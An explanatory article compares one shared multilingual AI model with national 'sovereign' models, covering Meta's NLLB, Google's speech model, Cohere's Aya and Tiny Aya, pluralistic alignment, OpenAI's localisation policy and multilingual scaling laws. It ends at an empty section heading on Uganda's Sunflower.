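# One multilingual AI model for every country, or national models? Aya, NLLB and the case for a shared model

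## How Meta, Google and Cohere built models for many languages

Multilingual AI models handle text or speech in more than one language. The largest now cover several hundred of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and in translation more than a thousand. Some researchers and companies think one such model, trained on many languages and then adapted to each place, can serve people everywhere, so countries don't need to build their own. Others want national models, often called sovereign AI, which a country builds or controls, or which someone else builds for it. Which side is right depends a good deal on what the model has to do, because translating a language, knowing the country where people speak it and reflecting those people's values are different abilities, and success at one is weak evidence for the others. The best-known attempts to build one model for speakers of many languages in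 many countries come from Meta, Google and the Canadian company Cohere.

Developers usually train a modern chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts missing or following words well. The text needs no labels, so developers can use text from across the web. A pretrained model has learned the patterns of a language but has not been trained to answer questions. Instruction finetuning trains it to do so, using pairs of requests and good answers.

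Both stages lack material for low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech to train on, however many people speak them. According to figures cited in *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022), 63.7% of websites were in English, although only 25.9% of internet users spoke it. Developers therefore rely on cross-lingual transfer, in which what a model learns in one language improves its performance in another, especially a related one. Transfer is the main technical reason for putting many languages into one model, but it has to outweigh capacity dilution, the loss of quality per language as more languages are added to a model of fixed size.

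### No Language Left Behind

In July 2022, Meta released NLLB-200, the model from its No Language Left Behind project. Meta AI presented it as a single model for 200 languages, including many, such as Kamba and Lao, that even the best existing tools supported badly or not at all. NLLB-200 only translates, so someone who types in a question in Igbo about a tax form gets the question back in English rather than an answer.

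Before building the model, the team interviewed 44 speakers of 36 low-resource languages. Many hoped that translation would help keep their languages in use, for instance by making it easier to read and write Wikipedia articles in them. Most of the 44 were immigrants living in the United States and Europe, and 17 worked in technology, so the interviews are weak evidence of opinion in the countries concerned.

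A translation model learns from parallel text, which is sentences paired with their translations. For many low-resource languages, hardly any exists apart from the Bible. In *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages*, published in *Nature*, Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2024) explain how they found more on the web. Software first sorted web text by language. A sentence encoder then turned each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences that had the same meaning in different languages. The team already had such an encoder for 93 languages. They used it as a teacher instead of retraining it for each new language. Small "student" encoders, each for one language or a few similar ones, were trained to give a sentence nearly the same numbers as the teacher gave its translation. This way, small languages didn't have to share one encoder's limited capacity with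 large ones.

With encoders for 148 languages in hand, the team could compare every sentence in one collection with every sentence in another. Closeness alone is a poor guide, because some sentences lie close to a great many others. The score therefore divides the similarity of two sentences by their average similarity to their nearest neighbours:

$$\text{score}(x,y)=\frac{\cos(x,y)}{\sum_{z\in NN_k(x)}\frac{\cos(x,z)}{2k}+\sum_{v\in NN_k(y)}\frac{\cos(y,v)}{2k}}$$

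Here cos is the cosine similarity of two points, and NN_k(x) is the set of k sentences in the other language nearest to x, with k = 4. The team set the threshold at 1.06, so two sentences counted as a translation only if they were at least 6% more similar to each other than to their nearest neighbours on average. The search produced more than 1.1 billion new sentence pairs. Together with back-translation, in which a machine translates ordinary text to make additional pairs, these raised the quality of translation into English from the languages with the least data by 12.5 points on chrF++, a measure of overlapping characters and words. The search also lets in mismatched pairs, which can teach a model to add offensive words that aren't in the original. In a test on ten translation directions, dropping about 30% of the pairs improved both quality and safety by around 5%.

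When one network is trained on all this, related languages help each other but unrelated ones interfere. The largest version of NLLB-200 addresses this with a mixture of experts. A quarter of its feed-forward layers, which process each word or word fragment separately, consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small gating network, which learned the routing during training, sends each word or fragment to two of them. The model can therefore hold 54.5 billion parameters but use only some of them at a time, whereas an ordinary network uses all of its parameters on every piece of text. When the team inspected the trained model, they found that the last layers of the part that reads the input processed all languages much alike. In the last layers of the part that writes the output, languages of the same family, and the Arabic dialects in particular, shared experts.

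Extra capacity increases the risk that the network memorises the few examples it has for a small language. The team countered this by switching off experts at random during training and by adding the language pairs most at risk late in the process. Together, these measures raised average chrF++ from 47.6 to 51.0.

To test the model, the team built FLORES-200, a set of sentences that human translators put into 204 languages. Because every language has the same sentences, researchers can score a translation between any two. The model's 202 languages give 202 × 201, or 40,602, translation directions. The usual score, BLEU, calculates what proportion of the one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the machine's output also occur in a human translation, combines the four proportions and lowers the result if the output is too short. A variant, spBLEU, first splits the text into standard fragments,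 so it also works for languages written without spaces.

NLLB-200 averaged 24.0 spBLEU against 16.7 for the best earlier system, which is the 44% improvement that Meta advertised. The comparison covers about 10,000 directions among the 101 languages of an older test, FLORES-101, so it does not measure quality in the hundred or so languages that NLLB-200 added. Scores also varied widely, averaging 41.2 for translation into English, 34.0 out of English and 23.7 between two other languages. BLEU has known faults as well, such as penalizing correct translations that use different words from the reference. Human raters judged more directly how well translations preserved meaning. Across 55 directions, they gave a mean score of 4.26 on a five-point scale, with 38 directions above 4. That is good evidence that the model translates usefully in many languages, but it does not measure the model's factual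 knowledge, because the facts in a translation come from the user's text.

Meta published the weights of NLLB-200, free for non-commercial use, along with smaller versions and the data tools. Four months after the launch, NLLB-200 was the third most used translation engine among Wikipedia editors, but it accounted for only 3.8% of published translations. Developers also used it to build other models, including Aya.

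### A thousand languages and more

In November 2022, Google announced a larger project, the 1,000 Languages Initiative, to develop an AI model that would "support" the 1,000 most spoken languages (Dean, 2022, *3 ways AI is scaling helpful technologies worldwide*). Dean expected the work to take many years and did not define "support", which could mean anything from transcribing a language to holding a conversation in it.

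The first result was the Universal Speech Model, which has 2 billion parameters and turns speech into text. Zhang and Qin (2023), in *Universal Speech Model (USM)*, called it "a critical first step". Zhang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Google USM*, describe pretraining it on 12 million hours of YouTube audio without transcripts, in which the model had to predict stretches that the developers had masked. An optional second stage added 28 billion sentences of written text in 1,140 languages. The developers then trained the model on transcribed speech, using 90,000 hours for the version that writes YouTube captions. Most of the audio, about 12 million hours, came from 55 well-resourced languages. Another 513 languages accounted for about 100,000 hours, less than 1% of the total.

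Speech researchers measure accuracy by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. On YouTube videos in 73 languages, two versions of the model averaged 26.7% and 29.8%. On FLEURS, a cleaner test in which people read sentences aloud in 102 languages, the best version reached 17.4% after finetuning on about ten hours of speech per language. For some languages the model improved greatly on existing tools. Its error rate for Yoruba was 30.6%, against 94.8% for OpenAI's Whisper.

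Two of Google's side experiments bear more directly on the case for a shared model. In the first, pretraining on the wider set of languages, rather than only the 55 large ones, cut the share of wrong characters from 9.5% to 8.5% in 27 newly covered languages and lowered the average over all 102. At this scale, then, adding languages did not worsen results for the others on average. In the second, the team froze the whole model and trained only a small add-on for each language, about 2% of the model's size. The error rate on FLEURS was 17.6%, almost the same as with full finetuning. Advocates of a universal model propose this same combination of a common core and small local additions, and it worked for transcription.

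What Google has delivered since then depends on the product:

- Google Translate gained 110 languages in June 2024, when Caswell (2024), in *110 new languages are coming to Google Translate*, restated the pledge as one to build "AI models", in the plural. By April 2026 it handled almost 250 languages, which Yao (2026), in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, equated with 95% of the world's population.
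- AI Mode, the version of Google Search that answers in conversation, worked in just under 100 languages in February 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Works In 53 New Languages* (2026).
- Live translation from speech to speech covered a little over 70, as Google's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) announced in the same month.

Four years on, Google's broadest product covers about a quarter of the thousand languages it promised, and the product closest to an adviser covers a tenth. Neither Yao's post nor the summit announcement mentions the thousand-language target. In September 2026, 60 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, set a different goal: within five years, an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages should be able to use AI in their own language and voice. Meta and Cohere are not on the list of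 signatories in the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). The new goal is measured in people rather than languages, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim of 95% coverage unless a language can be on Translate's menu and still be poorly served by AI. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Google has also been funding Project Vaani, an effort to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India.

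Meta passed 1,000 languages first, in narrower tasks. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) presented a speech recogniser that came close to Google's on the FLEURS benchmark. *Joint speech and text machine translation for up to 100 languages* (2025) described SeamlessM4T, one model that translates speech from 101 languages into text in 96 and speech in 36. Omnilingual ASR, another speech recogniser, followed in 2025, and the successor to NLLB followed in March 2026. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) report that this successor translates from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200.

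Those totals use a low standard, counting any language in which a model's output is better than trivial. By the team's stricter standard, the number of languages that models "understand sufficiently well" rose from about 200 to over 400. Thanks to cross-lingual transfer, general-purpose models can often make out text in a low-resource language, but they have more trouble writing it. When Alastruey and colleagues asked them to translate Bible text from English into 1,560 languages, the output often did not resemble the target language at all. A farmer might be able to ask such a model a question in a small language but not get the answer in it. The Omnilingual models narrow this gap between reading and writing. Versions with 1 to 8 billion parameters also matched or beat a general model of 70 billion at translation, so specialisation can make up for size, although these models specialise in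 a task and not in a country.

### Aya-101

Of these projects, only Aya set out to build an assistant. In February 2024, Cohere's research lab, Cohere For AI, released Aya-101, a model that follows instructions in 101 languages, with open weights and a licence that permits commercial use. At the start, the project mainly lacked examples of requests and answers in languages other than English.

To get them, the lab recruited volunteers through an online platform. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,997 registered contributors in 119 countries; the companion paper on the model gives 110 countries. Contributors wrote new pairs of prompts and answers, corrected existing ones and rated each other's work, and the guidelines encouraged material about their own language, history, literature and region. They produced 204,114 pairs in 65 languages. Asia supplied 58.8% of the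 contributions and Africa 27.4%, which is unusual in AI and speaks well for the method, but participation was uneven. India alone had 346 of the users, and several countries had one. The lab received too few contributions in at least 36 of the 101 languages it had hoped to cover.

Two hundred thousand examples are few for training a large model, so Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, combined them with other sources into a mix of 203 million. Most of the mix came from templates, which turn existing research datasets into requests and answers by inserting their contents into fixed sentences. Reviewers rejected half of the English templates and over a third of the others because they were repetitive, faulty or gave answers that were too short. The team made another 14 million examples by machine translation with NLLB. About half of these were translated from English instruction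 datasets, and the rest from ChatGPT users' prompts paired with English answers from Command, Cohere's commercial model.

For the base the team took mT5, an older Google model with 13 billion parameters, pretrained on text in 101 languages. They acknowledged that newer models were stronger, and chose mT5 because no other open generative model covered so many languages. The choice set the limits of the result. Wolof speakers had contributed enough to enter the volunteer dataset, yet the team had to leave their examples out of training because mT5 had never seen Wolof. (Cohere's later Aya models cover fewer languages than Aya-101.)

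Finetuning ran for 30,000 steps, enough for about 25 million examples, so the team had to decide which of the 203 million the model would see. Sampling in proportion to size would have buried the volunteers' work, which makes up 0.1% of the mix. Üstün and colleagues instead gave each source a fixed share of the training and compared three sets of shares:

| Source | Examples | Human-heavy | Translation-heavy | Template-heavy |
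|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' pairs (Aya Dataset) | 199,500 | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| xP3x templates | 168 million | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| Aya templates | 18.9 million | 4% | 1.5% | 10% |
| Other licensed datasets | 1.65 million | 6% | 3.5% | 10% |
| English datasets translated with NLLB | 7.5 million | 30% | 47.5% | 20% |
| Command's answers translated with NLLB | 6.8 million | 15% | 22.5% | 10% |

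When the volunteers' examples make up 25% of training, the model trains on each one about 31 times. Machine-translated examples still have a larger share in every column. They are 7% of the mix by count but between 30% and 70% of what the model trains on.

The fairest test of this recipe is the comparison with mT0x, which the team built from the same mT5 base for the same 101 languages, but with only the template data and no pruning. Aya-101 did 13.1% better on tasks that require choosing among given answers and 11.7% better on translating, summarising and answering questions. Human judges in seven languages preferred its responses 75% of the time. Since both models share a base, the gain must come from the better data. The human test was narrow, however, because all seven languages belong to the paper's higher-resourced group and the people who selected the prompts deliberately left out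 culturally specific ones.

Okapi offers a comparison closer to the dispute over national models, because its developers finetuned a separate model for each language. Unlike Aya-101, Okapi also had preference training, an extra stage that rewards better answers, and Üstün and colleagues expected it to be a strong rival. Aya-101 still scored higher on average on a machine-translated version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from science to the humanities, even though its prompts contained five worked examples and Okapi's contained 25. One shared model can evidently beat a set of language-specific ones, but this result does not isolate the effect of sharing, because Okapi's models had 7 billion parameters each, about half of Aya-101's, and were built on different base models. Okapi was also not really a national effort, because its training data consisted of English instructions translated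 by ChatGPT.

Aya-101 has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because translating an example doesn't change its subject. One of the English sources, Dolly, consists of 15,000 requests and answers written by employees of the American software company Databricks, and the translations into 93 languages still reflect those employees' concerns. The team also trained a safer version, which human experts judged to give 78% to 89% fewer harmful responses to malicious prompts. Üstün and colleagues warn that the translated data skews towards Western viewpoints, and the safety training towards an English-speaking view of what counts as harm.

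## The case for one shared model adapted to each country

A Western skew in a model's training data is a reason to correct the model, but not necessarily to build another one. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, a policy statement of 6 February 2026, makes this argument most plainly. It says that "only a small number of countries" can develop frontier models, the most capable of their time, so most governments must work out "how to adapt the best available AI" to their circumstances. The company adds that governments keep asking for "sovereign AI they can build with us".

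OpenAI sells such systems, so its account of what governments want is weak evidence, but its premise about cost is harder to dispute. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) likewise describes models like those behind ChatGPT as out of reach for every country except the United States and China. Albergotti reports that even OpenAI finds it too expensive to retrain its models for a local market. Instead, it adjusts a finished model with further training, for instance to make better use of the dialect samples already in the pretraining text. Google's speech experiments gave some support to the other two premises, that small languages gain from sharing a network with large ones and that a small add-on is enough to adapt the network.

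Those experiments concern language, and applying their results to values takes a further argument. Igbo grammar does not contradict Finnish grammar, so a large enough network can learn both, and what it learns about one language may help with another. But moral views do contradict each other, and if one user's community holds that children must take in their ageing parents while another's holds that parents should not expect it, even a larger network cannot give a single verdict that is right for both. A shared model therefore needs a rule for deciding which view to give each user.

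### Three forms of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to find such rules by training or steering a model to represent differing human values instead of one set. Ordinary preference training works against this because it fits a model to what raters prefer on average and treats their disagreement as noise. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three alternatives, Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. The differences are easiest to see with a question such as whether adult children should take their ageing parents into their home.

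A model with Overton pluralism presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Asked about ageing parents, the model would explain that many people see housing them as a duty, that others think children must ensure their parents get good care but not necessarily at home, and that others leave it to the family's wishes or to public services. To find the window, Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping the answers and dropping those with too little support. They leave open whom to survey. Suppose the minimum is 10%, and that 4% of people in one country and 40% in another think children have no such duty. Surveying only the first country would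 remove that view from the answer, while pooling the two countries would keep it if they were equally large. A window that is too wide creates false balance, and even a well-chosen one leaves the user without a recommendation.

In steerable pluralism, the model receives an attribute along with the question, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value, and has to answer faithfully from that standpoint. A model steered towards Confucian ethics would probably defend the duty as part of the respect children owe their parents, while one steered towards personal independence might suggest a flat nearby. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists adaptation to particular cultures as a popular use of this form. This form best fits the idea of a shared model with national versions, but somebody has to choose the attribute. A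 daughter-in-law who will do most of the caring may reject the view her government has selected for the whole country. Broad attributes also invite stereotypes, as Sorensen and colleagues warn, since "our culture" covers people who disagree.

Distributional pluralism requires the model to give each answer as often as a chosen population G does:

$$P(M(x)=y)=P_G(y\mid x)$$

Here x is the question, y a possible answer and M(x) the model's response. If 70% of a country's adults said yes to housing parents, 20% said it depends and 10% said no, a model asked a thousand times should answer yes about 700 times. This is useful for simulating an opinion poll but odd for someone who wants advice, because the answer depends on chance and a neighbour may get the opposite one. The formula does not specify whether G should be a country's citizens, its residents or everyone who speaks its language, or what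 to do when a common opinion is harmful. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no training procedure explicitly aimed at matching a group's distribution of answers, and their initial experiments suggested that standard alignment makes models worse at it.

The techniques have improved since then. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a general model with separate models for particular communities and used another model to merge their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to present the range of views by itself. For steering, the 2026 survey cites methods such as Group Preference Optimization, which adapts a model to a group's preferences from very little information. Pluralistic models are becoming easier to build, but none of these methods determines whose opinions should define them.

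### Training one model against local harms

Cohere For AI, the lab behind Aya, tested whether one model can learn to avoid both harms that people recognise everywhere and harms that make sense only locally. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write requests that might draw a harmful answer, about 900 per language, and to label each one as global or local. A request for help with suicide is global. A Filipino request to explain why the Badjao should not go to school is local, because a reader has to know that the Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out. About a third of the 7,419 requests were local, from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

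These were too few for training, so the team took 100 requests per language, half of them local, and had a Cohere model write variations. Two Cohere models answered each variation, and OpenAI's GPT-4 picked the better answer. The resulting 5,457 examples made up 15% of the training mix, and general requests the rest. The team first finetuned a later Aya model, with 8 billion parameters, on the preferred answers in six languages. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which also uses the rejected answers. It minimises

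$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_+)-r(y_-)\,]\big),\qquad r(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where r(y) measures how much likelier the answer y to a request x has become, π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability it gave before this stage, y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the preferences count. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

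On a common set of requests in all six languages, the share of harmful answers fell by 54.7%. Answers to ordinary questions improved too, beating the base model's 71% of the time. On the native speakers' original requests, harm fell in every language, though by only 32.1% in French against 79.0% in Arabic. The team also varied which kind of harm the model saw in training:

| Safety examples in training | Harmful answers to local requests | Harmful answers to global requests |
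|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

The base model's rates work out to about 26% and 36%. Training on local harms alone worked best even against global harms. If that holds up, it supports a shared model, because examples from one country would then benefit users in others. The effect was much weaker without the DPO stage. After finetuning alone, the three mixes differed by less than two points, and the mix with both kinds of example gave the lowest rate of local harm. In French, local harm rose, and the team could not explain why.

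GPT-4 is also a doubtful judge of local harm. In a sample of answers, native speakers rated 56.7% of the base model's and 30.5% of the trained model's as harmful, while GPT-4 rated 30.8% and 14.4% as harmful. Aakanksha and colleagues took the agreement between the two, about 80% on the trained model's answers, as support for their method. By the human ratings harm still fell by 46%, so the improvement is real, but GPT-4 found only about half as much harm as native speakers did. GPT-4 also chose the preferred answers for training, so although people from each culture wrote the requests, an American model's choices determined which answers counted as good.

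A user in France loses nothing when a model refuses to disparage the Badjao, so one model can learn the prohibitions of both places at once. The team did not test the hardest part of the dispute, requests that one culture condemns and another considers normal. A shared model cannot satisfy both cultures on these requests by refusing more.

### What OpenAI lets a country change

In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments help with data centres and a customised ChatGPT for their citizens. The company aimed for ten projects in the first phase and promised AI "of, by, and for the needs of each particular country". But as Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* pointed out, it was unclear how far OpenAI would customise the chatbot. The company answered that question in its February 2026 policy.

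The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, limits how far they can be adapted to each country. Under its "red-line principles", which apply to every deployment, OpenAI promises not to let its models enable severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them for manipulation or to erode participation in civic life. OpenAI makes further promises about its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. In those, localization may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces ChatGPT to omit something, it must state in each affected answer what type of information was removed and why, though not the information itself. It must also mark any information added.

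OpenAI is trying this with students in Estonia, using a version of ChatGPT that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. It reported no results when it announced the pilot. Estonia is a favourable case because the mathematics syllabus, for example, is a fact about the country, and few people outside Estonia will object if a model follows it. The pilot may show that a shared model can learn about a country, but it is a poor test of whether one can represent values that its developer does not share.

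The policy is less clear about values than about facts. OpenAI wants localized AI to reflect "cultural norms and values", yet it requires ChatGPT to keep an objective point of view everywhere. In a country where most people expect children to house their parents, a localized ChatGPT could presumably use the proper forms of address, explain the law on supporting parents and describe the care homes available. It is unclear whether ChatGPT could also tell a user that the duty is binding. A moral duty is not a fact in the ordinary sense, so the rule about facts doesn't clearly forbid this, but an objective answer would mention the people who reject the duty. In practice, OpenAI seems to offer steerable pluralism for style and local knowledge, and something close to Overton pluralism for contested questions.

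These limits survived OpenAI's rewrite of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red-line principles unchanged. 日本時事新聞's comparison, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), confirms that OpenAI still promises to let ChatGPT users see the important rules behind its behaviour and the reasons for them. Objectivity remains a strong default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one based on guesses about what they want to hear. OpenAI also added a default of following relevant social norms, which could give local custom more weight, depending on whose norms count as relevant. The Spec describes intentions, and OpenAI admits that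 its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

Anthropic relies on one text, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), for Claude users everywhere. It covers all of the company's mainline, general-access models, although some specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic wants Claude to act, where it can, in ways that people of many traditions and worldviews could reasonably accept, and to give balanced information on contested questions. If a user asks about ageing parents, Claude should therefore set out the main views and help the user reason from their own commitments. This is close to Overton pluralism, with any steering left to individual users. Anthropic doesn't have to decide what the Estonian or the Emirati view is. But if its staff have too narrow an idea of what is reasonable, users in every country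 get the same narrow range of views.

### The UAE version of ChatGPT

On the day OpenAI published its localization policy, Albergotti reported that the company was working on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. The partners expected the model to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and possibly to have content restrictions. OpenAI officials said it was for the government's own use. A person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

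This is one anonymous account of a hope, from a time when the partners were still working out the details, and it does not show that OpenAI agreed. The hope is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to leave the balance of facts alone, but that promise may not apply. OpenAI made it for products that it offers directly to consumers, and a chatbot for ministries is arguably something else. The Spec also lets developers ask for a particular perspective, and G42 might count as a developer. Only the red lines would then limit the chatbot, and merely favouring the monarchy might not cross them.

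Ordinary residents would still have the global ChatGPT. OpenAI plans to comply where Emirati law prohibits some content, and to inform the user. Albergotti imagines a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might be told that the request violates the law. This is censorship, but users can see it and look elsewhere. Albergotti expects AI to be harder for governments to control than social media, partly because people can turn to open models small enough to run on a phone.

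A notice is less useful when finetuning gives a model a political slant than when ChatGPT blocks an answer, because a blocked answer is a definite omission that OpenAI can report. Finetuning shifts the probabilities of many possible answers at once, so a model could come to mention a government's achievements first and its critics last without any particular passage being removed. OpenAI permits changes of tone but forbids changes of balance, and it would have to decide which this is. Outsiders could check by asking the local and global versions the same political questions, but the policy doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing such a comparison.

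Critics of shared models can object that a foreign company still sets the limits on what each country can adapt. OpenAI writes the Spec and trains its models to follow it, and governments must work within it. The October version was the eighth since May 2024, so the limits can also change without any vote in the countries that rely on the models. The US government also has influence, since OpenAI runs the programme in coordination with it. OpenAI expects partner countries to invest in its Stargate data-centre project, and thus in "continued US-led AI leadership". A country that depends on this arrangement could also lose access to the model.

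The reply is that limits a government cannot change protect the people it governs. When OpenAI launched the programme, it listed preventing governments from using AI "to amass control" among its democratic principles, and Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told Axios that the company wanted to protect "individual freedoms". The argument has force in the UAE, because if the country relied only on its own model, no outside company could insist on a notice when the model left something out. But the protection lasts only as long as OpenAI is willing to refuse a customer, and here it has a financial reason not to. MGX, an investment firm that G42 backs, bought a stake in OpenAI in October 2025, and Albergotti writes that Emirati capital may be crucial as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seeks another $50 billion.

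The reply is weaker for democracies. If Estonia's parliament wanted a chatbot for its schools to follow different rules on, say, hate speech, it would face the same fixed limits as the Emirati monarchy, and OpenAI would be overruling representatives whom voters can remove. When minorities need protection from an elected majority, democracies usually leave that to their own courts.

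## The case for national and regional models

One argument for national models is control. If Estonia owned a model, its parliament could set the model's rules. That argument would hold even if ChatGPT's Estonian were faultless. Researchers argue separately, on technical grounds, that narrower models are less affected by capacity dilution. The technical argument has no bearing on who should own a model. For example, an American company could train a different model for every region of the world, and a public project in Switzerland has trained a single model on more than a thousand languages.

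### What each added language costs

A network stores what it learns in a fixed number of parameters, so languages compete for capacity. Early evidence for this capacity dilution was mixed. Some researchers blamed tokenizers, the software that splits text into words or fragments of words, because a tokenizer shared by many languages may split each of them badly. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) ruled out this explanation by giving each tested language its own tokenizer. They trained more than 10,000 models and estimated how much text in the tested language they would have had to add or remove to match the effect of adding other languages.

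Chang and colleagues found that adding a billion tokens from ten similar languages helped a language with only a million tokens about as much as 22% more text of its own would. The same addition harmed a language with a billion tokens as much as deleting 63% of its text. They concluded that training on a very large number of languages might not be best for any of them. But their largest model had 45 million parameters, and Aya-101 has almost 300 times as many.

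With larger models the effect looks much milder. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a study by researchers at Google and three American universities, ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They fitted a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text in a language:

$$\text{loss}=E+\frac{a\,K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{b\,K^{-0.04}}{D^{\beta}}$$

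Here K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in each language. E is the error that no amount of training removes. The other letters and the two powers of K are constants fitted to the experiments. The first fraction is the error due to limited model capacity, and it grows with the number of languages because its power of K is positive (0.11). The second shrinks slightly as languages are added because its power is negative (−0.04), which means that each language needs less text of its own when it can learn from others.

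To add languages without making the existing ones worse, a developer has to keep both fractions constant. If the number of languages grows by a factor r, the model must grow by r^(0.11/α) and the total text by r^(1−0.04/β). Doubling the number of languages takes a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much text, according to *ATLAS*, a shorter account for developers (Longpre and Ebrahimi, 2026). That text covers twice as many languages, so each one needs only 83% as much as before.

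The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of text. Doubling the number of languages requires a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much text, which multiplies the computing by 1.96. Two separate models, each for half the languages, would need twice the computing of one of them, so by this estimate sharing saves only about 2%. A shared model also needs 17% less text per language, which matters for low-resource languages because they have little text. However, every answer comes from a model 18% larger than a separate model would need to be.

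The rule is least reliable for the languages at the center of this debate. It assumes that every language gets an equal share of training and doesn't account for repeated text, but a developer with little Igbo text can reach an equal share only by repeating it. In the experiments on Hindi and Swahili, heavy repetition brought diminishing gains.

It also matters which languages share the model. Longpre and colleagues scored pairs of languages for how much training on one helped the other, with zero meaning no effect. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39, so on average the languages interfered with each other, but less when they shared a script. Close relatives such as Indonesian and Malay helped each other. This favours regional models, though they would probably perform worse if they left out English, which was among the five best partners for 19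 of 30 languages, more than any other language.

*Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* offers the simpler hypothesis that the loss for a language family depends only on its share of the data, not on which languages make up the rest. If so, it would hardly matter which families were grouped together. But Longpre and colleagues' formula, which counts the contribution of other languages separately, predicted the results of new mixtures better.

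### From Aya-101 to Tiny Aya

Cohere's next model after Aya-101, Aya 23, covered only 23 languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (Naufil, 2026) attributes the reduction to the team's finding that adding so many languages was hurting performance. Aya Expanse, released later in 2024, also covered 23. Limited model capacity may not be the whole explanation. By the ATLAS rule, expanding from 23 languages to 101 without losing performance requires a model only about 1.4 times as large but about three times as much text, which may not exist for the smaller languages.

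In 2026 Cohere went back up to 70 languages with Tiny Aya, which has just 3.35 billion parameters and can run on a phone. Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026) describe a compromise between one model and many in *Tiny Aya*. They pretrained a single base model on all 70 languages, then finetuned it once on all regions together and once on each of three regional groups. They then merged each regional model with the global one, in the simplest case by taking a weighted average of their parameters. Without merging, regional training could weaken a model's safety and its ability to follow instructions across languages. The result is one global version and three regional ones: Earth for Africa and West Asia, Fire for South Asia, and Water for Europe and the Asia-Pacific.

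The regional versions beat the global one at translating from English into their own regions' languages, by an average of 5.5 chrF points in South Asia but only 1.7 in Africa. On other tasks the benefit varied, and overall performance changed little. Fire and Water, whose regional training included no African languages, were significantly worse in those languages. On a safety test in ten languages, the global version responded safely 91.1% of the time and the regional ones between 87.8% and 90.0%. The gains were modest, but finetuning took less than a day on 16 chips, whereas training the base model took 256 chips and 6 trillion tokens.

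Researchers disagree about how evenly Tiny Aya serves its languages. On school mathematics problems in African languages, its global version got 39.2% right, against 20.9% for Qwen3.5-4B, a slightly larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Across all 35 languages in that test, Qwen3.5-4B was ahead by 62.5% to 52.8%, even though it supports 201 languages to Tiny Aya's 70. The way a developer divides training among languages evidently matters at least as much as the number of languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports that Tiny Aya is strongly skewed towards the languages with the most data. That skew may partly come from languages such as Abkhaz and Bororo, which are in the test but which Tiny Aya does not support.

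Cohere wrote in its launch post, quoted in BetaKit's *From Amharic to Zulu*, that the future of multilingual AI "will not be one giant model" but an ecosystem "shaped by many voices". Tiny Aya consists of several models, but they all share the same base model and belong to Cohere.

### Uganda's Sunflower

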